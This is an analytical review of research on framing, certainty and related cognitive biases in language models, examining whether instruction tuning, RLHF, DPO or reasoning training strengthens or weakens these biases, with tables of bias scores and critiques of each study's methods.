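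The certainty effect is the closest of these to risky-choice framing. In one version, a model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, both probabilities are four times as high, so the $4,000 has an 80% chance and the $3,000 is certain. People tend to choose the $4,000 gamble in the first version and the sure $3,000 in the second. A preference for certainty may also help explain why people choose the sure option when the disease problem is worded in terms of lives saved. But the certainty effect is not a framing effect, because the probabilities differ between the two versions.

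The bias score is the share of answers that choose a target option in the version meant to produce the bias, minus the share in the control version. For the certainty effect, the target is the $3,000 option. A positive score means the model shifted in the same direction as people do.

| Model | Decoy (expensive target) | Decoy (cheaper target) | Certainty | Belief (valid arguments) | Belief (invalid arguments) |
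|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

In all three families, the tuned models had higher certainty and belief scores than the pretrained model, though the increase in the certainty effect from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. The results for the decoy effect were mixed.

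The T5 and Mistral pairs are the best evidence about instruction tuning, because Itzhak and colleagues knew that the models' developers had used no other kind of post-training. The GPT models are harder to interpret. The certainty score rose from 0.24 for text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF, to 0.67 for text-davinci-003, which was. Itzhak and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF can strengthen biases, but OpenAI did not publish the full details of either model, so the two may differ in other ways. The score of 0.67 also fell to 0.43 when the prompt included one unrelated example question.

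A pretrained model can have a low bias score and still be biased. In the decoy questions, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. A model that chooses by position barely responds to the content of the options, so its score is weak evidence of any preference it may have learned.

Adding example questions to the prompt can help a pretrained model understand the task. Doing so raised pretrained Mistral-7B's certainty score from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. The tuned version's score also rose with examples, while the other pretrained models' scores stayed low. Instruction tuning may therefore have brought out a bias that Mistral already had.

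### Swapping the instruction data

Instruction tuning does not strengthen every bias in every model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found an exception to the earlier pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Instruction tuning had raised T5's certainty score from 0.09 to 0.17 and its belief score for valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50. In OLMo-7B, the same scores fell from 0.00 to −0.13 and from 0.04 to −0.32. The belief score for invalid arguments rose in both models.

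The two models had different pretraining and different instruction data, so either could explain the contrast. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained each pretrained model on both instruction datasets. T5's original instruction data, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format, while OLMo's, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants. The researchers trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples. They tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases, including the framing effect.

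Full training would have been expensive, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. When trained on its own original dataset, each model still improved at least 85% as much as it had with full tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The table gives the framing scores, along with those of the original models, whose developers had trained all the parameters.

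| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Score in each of the three runs | Mean | Original fully tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.47 | – |
| T5-11B | Flan | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.13 | – |

In the new runs, the pretrained model affected the framing score far more than the dataset did. Every OLMo run scored higher than every T5 run, by an average of about 0.38. Changing the dataset moved the average score by only about 0.04.

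The original models do not fit this pattern. Flan-T5 scored 0.44, higher than the original OLMo and four times the average of the new T5 runs on the same kind of data. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the new runs varied widely, but none of the six T5 runs scored above 0.29. The original Flan-T5 also had full rather than low-rank tuning, on about 40 times as many examples, so the new runs may understate how much instruction tuning can change a framing effect.

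The experiment also cannot show whether instruction tuning raised or lowered the framing effect, because the study gives no framing score for either base model. Its evidence for the influence of pretraining is the similarity between tuned models. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so a difference between them may not come from the text.

The models answered on rating scales, and each score is the difference between two ratings divided by the larger one. The test did not ask the models to choose between a sure option and a gamble, so the scores are not framing gaps either.

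Results across all 32 biases suggest that pretraining matters more than instruction data, but the difference is modest. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 bias scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. The average distance was 1.18 for models with the same pretraining and 1.33 for models with different pretraining. It was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data.

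They found the same pattern in six versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which other groups had fully tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. Low-rank tuning therefore cannot fully explain the general result, though it may still explain the framing scores.

Swapping datasets also can't show whether models learn a bias from the data unless the datasets differ in that bias. If the example answers in Flan and Tulu-2 had equally strong framing effects, swapping them would not change the models' framing effects, even if models copied the bias in the data perfectly. The researchers did not measure the framing effect in either dataset.

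OLMo's framing score ranged from 0.32 to 0.66 across training runs with the same starting model, data and settings. A developer normally releases only one run, so a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 between two released models, such as a base model and its chatbot version, could easily be chance.

### Comparing base and chat models

The main early evidence on preference training comes from Llama 2, which Meta released in three sizes, each as a base model and a chat model. The chat models had both instruction tuning and RLHF. Tjuatja and colleagues concluded that the chat models reacted less than the base models to changes in survey wording that affect people, and more to meaningless changes such as typos.

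The survey change closest to framing used 40 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair asking whether to allow something and the other asking whether to forbid it. People are usually more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The measure is therefore the percentage answering "no" to "allow" minus the percentage answering "yes" to "forbid", and a positive result matches the human pattern.

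| Size of Llama 2 | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −60 | −7 |
| 13 billion parameters | −55 | −7 |
| 70 billion parameters | −42 | 4 |

None of the chat models' results differs significantly from zero, so chat training appears to have removed the base models' very large effect. But that effect ran opposite to the human one, and it could be explained more simply by a tendency to answer "yes" or to choose option A, which is always "yes" in the published examples. A model that answered "yes" to 80% of questions regardless of content would score 20 − 80 = −60, almost exactly the smallest base model's result.

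In line with this explanation, the base models shifted most on the questions they answered most consistently, with correlations between uncertainty and shift of −0.71 to −0.79. A model that almost always picks A would produce this pattern. Chat training may therefore have removed a habit of answering "yes" or "A" without changing how the models respond to the word "forbid".

The near-zero results for the chat models are also imprecise. For the largest chat model, the reported significance test implies a 95% interval of roughly −9 to 17 points, so the model may still have a moderate framing effect in the same direction as humans.

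Other changes to the questions gave mixed results. Leading questions, such as those beginning "Wouldn't you agree", shifted the largest chat model's answers by 11 points and the largest base model's by 7. Adding or removing a middle option usually affected the chat models more. Meaningless changes gave clearer results. Where they significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger for the chat version in 23 of 29 cases, and effects on the chat version were 81% larger on average.

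Even where chat training clearly changed a model, RLHF may not have caused the change. Solar is a version of the largest Llama 2 model with instruction tuning but no RLHF. On all five kinds of survey change, it differed from the base model in the same direction as the chat model did. Its result for the "allow" and "forbid" questions was 7, compared with 4 for the chat model and −42 for the base model. Solar's developers and Meta used different instruction data, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that instruction tuning alone could have caused much of the change. The Llama 3.1 comparison by Cheung and colleagues has the same limitation.

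A more recent study covers many more models but cannot separate the stages. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote between options A and B. Everyone survives if most people choose B, but those who choose B die if most people choose A. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the description emphasized that choosing A guarantees survival, and in 68.8% when it emphasized that everyone survives if B wins.

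That 64.5-point difference is very large, but the second description is less complete. It never states that people who choose A are always safe, although a careful reader can infer it. The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which turns slight preferences into nearly unanimous ones.

The effect varied between model families, from 10 points for DeepSeek to 100 for Mistral. Those families differ in their training text, size and post-training, and Wang and Zhang say their study cannot establish a causal link between training methods and framing.

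### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared models after separate stages of post-training, as well as finished reasoning and conversational models. Seven of their 20 models were commercial or frontier systems. The other 13 were versions of Qwen and Olmo, including six intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, a later series than OLMo-7B. Each model answered each of the 324 questions 10 times at a temperature of 1. The questions differed in the order of the options, whether the model had to explain its choice, and whether it saw the odds or a list of past payoffs.

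The researchers also recruited 360 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person made six choices between prospects from the same set, and the researchers pooled everyone's answers for the analysis.

All the questions came from three pairs of prospects:

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 / $32.64 |
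| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 / $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 / $0.80 |

The researchers made the loss version by putting the word "Lose" before the payoffs. This tests the reflection effect, although they call it framing. The option with the better average payoff switches in all three pairs, so a model that always maximizes its average payoff reverses every choice and gets a perfect score for "frame consistency".

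The reasoning models came close to this standard. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always maximizes its average payoff. For the conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Their choices were not much like people's either. The highest correlation between any of the seven models and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku.

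Ge and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing while conversational models are highly sensitive to it, but the results instead show that reasoning models respond correctly when gains become losses. Another result does concern presentation alone, since the order of the two options has no bearing on what they are worth. Changing the order hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but strongly affected the conversational models' choices.

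The researchers were surprised that people seemed much less sensitive to framing than conversational models did. Their frame consistency measure may explain this. If half the participants choose the gamble in each version, gain and loss, the group gets a perfect score, even if everyone chose at random. A model that gambles every time in both versions scores 0. When the researchers fitted a version of prospect theory to the human choices, people seemed to choose between losses almost at random, although that estimate was very uncertain. A group that splits evenly on losses scores at least 0.5, whatever it chooses for gains.

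### Which stage produced the difference?

Three pairs of open models allow a closer comparison, because the two models in each pair have the same developer and size. For each model, Ge and colleagues estimated how decisively it chose the option that the fitted theory valued more highly. The estimates run from 0.01, or almost random choice, to an upper limit of 1,000. The table gives the estimates for gains, then losses, when the models saw the odds directly.

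| Model family | Conversational version (gains / losses) | Reasoning version (gains / losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The reasoning version was more decisive in every pair, and the fitted theory predicted its choices better. Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause. They advise against relying on the exact estimates, because different combinations of values can fit the same choices.

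Olmo 3 could also be tested after each stage of training. Both versions had supervised training on example answers, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. The figures are again for gains first, then losses.

| Stage just completed | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 309 / 130 | 1,000 / 509 |
| DPO | 320 / 142 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

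The two versions already differed after supervised training, and neither DPO nor reinforcement learning brought them closer together. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of either later stage, and suggest that supervised training may be the main source of the difference. This is evidence that preference training doesn't generally make models much more or less rational about simple gambles.

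Olmo-3-7B-Think was an exception when the models saw lists of past payoffs instead of the odds. Its estimates rose from 22 for gains and 11 for losses after supervised training to 1,000 and 824 after DPO. The change was smaller in the larger reasoning model, which was already fairly decisive. DPO may therefore help some models with harder versions of the task, but a single model is weak evidence.

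Olmo's training history complicates the idea that reasoning training is enough by itself to make a model's choices decisive. The conversational version started from the reasoning version's checkpoint after supervised training, so it had already learned from worked examples of reasoning. Its choices then became less decisive after further supervised training on conversational examples. Either this training undid some of what the model had learned, or the difference comes from the steps that a reasoning model writes out before it chooses.

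Asking a conversational model to explain its choice does not adequately test the second possibility. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus a brief explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Asking for a mathematical explanation often made conversational models less rational than asking for a single sentence did. Comparing the same model with its reasoning stage switched on and off would be a better test.

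Some models also remained sensitive to changes in presentation after reasoning training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given a short list of past payoffs instead of the true odds, its estimates fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.82 for losses. Some change is reasonable because the list does not give exactly the same information as the odds, but the size of the drop suggests that the model chose well mainly when it could put the numbers straight into a calculation.

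### How a consistent model can still change its advice

The reasoning models' apparent stability is hard to reconcile with the results for advice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of their recommendations when Zhang and colleagues reworded the odds. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, so differences between models cannot fully explain the discrepancy.

Ge and colleagues changed the payoffs, while Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, which explains much of the conflict between their results.

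The tasks also differ in how far calculation can settle the answer. In all three of Ge and colleagues' pairs, one option has a better average payoff, even if only by 10 cents, so a model that calculates the averages has a reason to choose the same option every time. Advice about investing in a friend's startup also depends on how much the user could gain and how badly she needs her savings. Two answers may then be almost equally defensible, and different wording could easily change which one the model gives.

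The disease problem is an intermediate case, because a model that calculated the averages would find them tied and have to choose on some other basis. A model could therefore answer all of Ge and colleagues' questions correctly and still be susceptible to the original framing effect.

The measured framing effect can also depend on which answers are allowed. Ge and colleagues asked for one of two options, whereas Zhang and colleagues also allowed "uncertain", and nearly all the changes in advice were to or from that answer. Without it, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro might have seemed far more stable. Loss wording also raised the models' stated confidence by an average of 0.35 on a five-point scale, which fits a move from "uncertain" to "no".

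Neither study tested how reasoning models choose between a sure option and a gamble when the outcomes are reworded. Chandramouli and Gernand used such choices, and two of their six models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were among Ge and colleagues' conversational models. But all six answered without a reasoning stage, so the results cannot show whether reasoning would have reduced the framing gap.

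The most plausible reading is that reasoning reduces the influence of presentation when a calculation gives a clear answer, and does so less when the answer depends on judgment. The evidence is indirect because it comes from different tasks and mostly from different models.

### Why these studies cannot identify the labels as a cause

None of the five studies measured framing effects in post-training data, and none compared training runs that differed only in whether the data contained such effects.

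| Study | What differed between the models | What the test changed |
|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues, 2023 | Instruction tuning, and RLHF in one family | Options, probabilities or the content of arguments |
| Itzhak and colleagues, 2025 | Pretrained model and instruction data | Many things, including framing on rating scales |
| Tjuatja and colleagues | Instruction tuning and RLHF combined | Survey wording and format |
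| Wang and Zhang | Almost everything | Description of a vote |
| Ge and colleagues | Reasoning training, and separate stages for Olmo 3 | Gains to losses, order and presentation |

The 2025 experiment by Itzhak and colleagues comes closest, because they chose the data themselves and repeated each training run. But they changed the whole instruction dataset at once, including its topics, format and style. They also used example answers rather than preference labels, so the experiment does not bear directly on annotators' choices.

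The Olmo checkpoints isolate the preference-training stage, but they do not isolate the influence of wording on the labels. Ge and colleagues do not describe who or what judged the answers in the DPO data, or how the requests were worded. Their estimates also measure how decisively a model chooses, not how much its choices depend on wording.

If a study found that a model's framing gap grew after preference training, annotators swayed by wording could be the cause. The gap could also have grown because of a general preference for bold advice, as in the example where it grew from 8 points to 40, or because training made the model more decisive. The reward model might also have inherited a sensitivity to wording from the language model it was built on. Only a comparison with corrected labels would distinguish the first explanation from the others.

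Finding the same framing effect in the base and finished models would not rule out an influence from the preference labels either. Preference training might add 0.9 to the effect in log-odds, and reasoning training might then remove the same amount.
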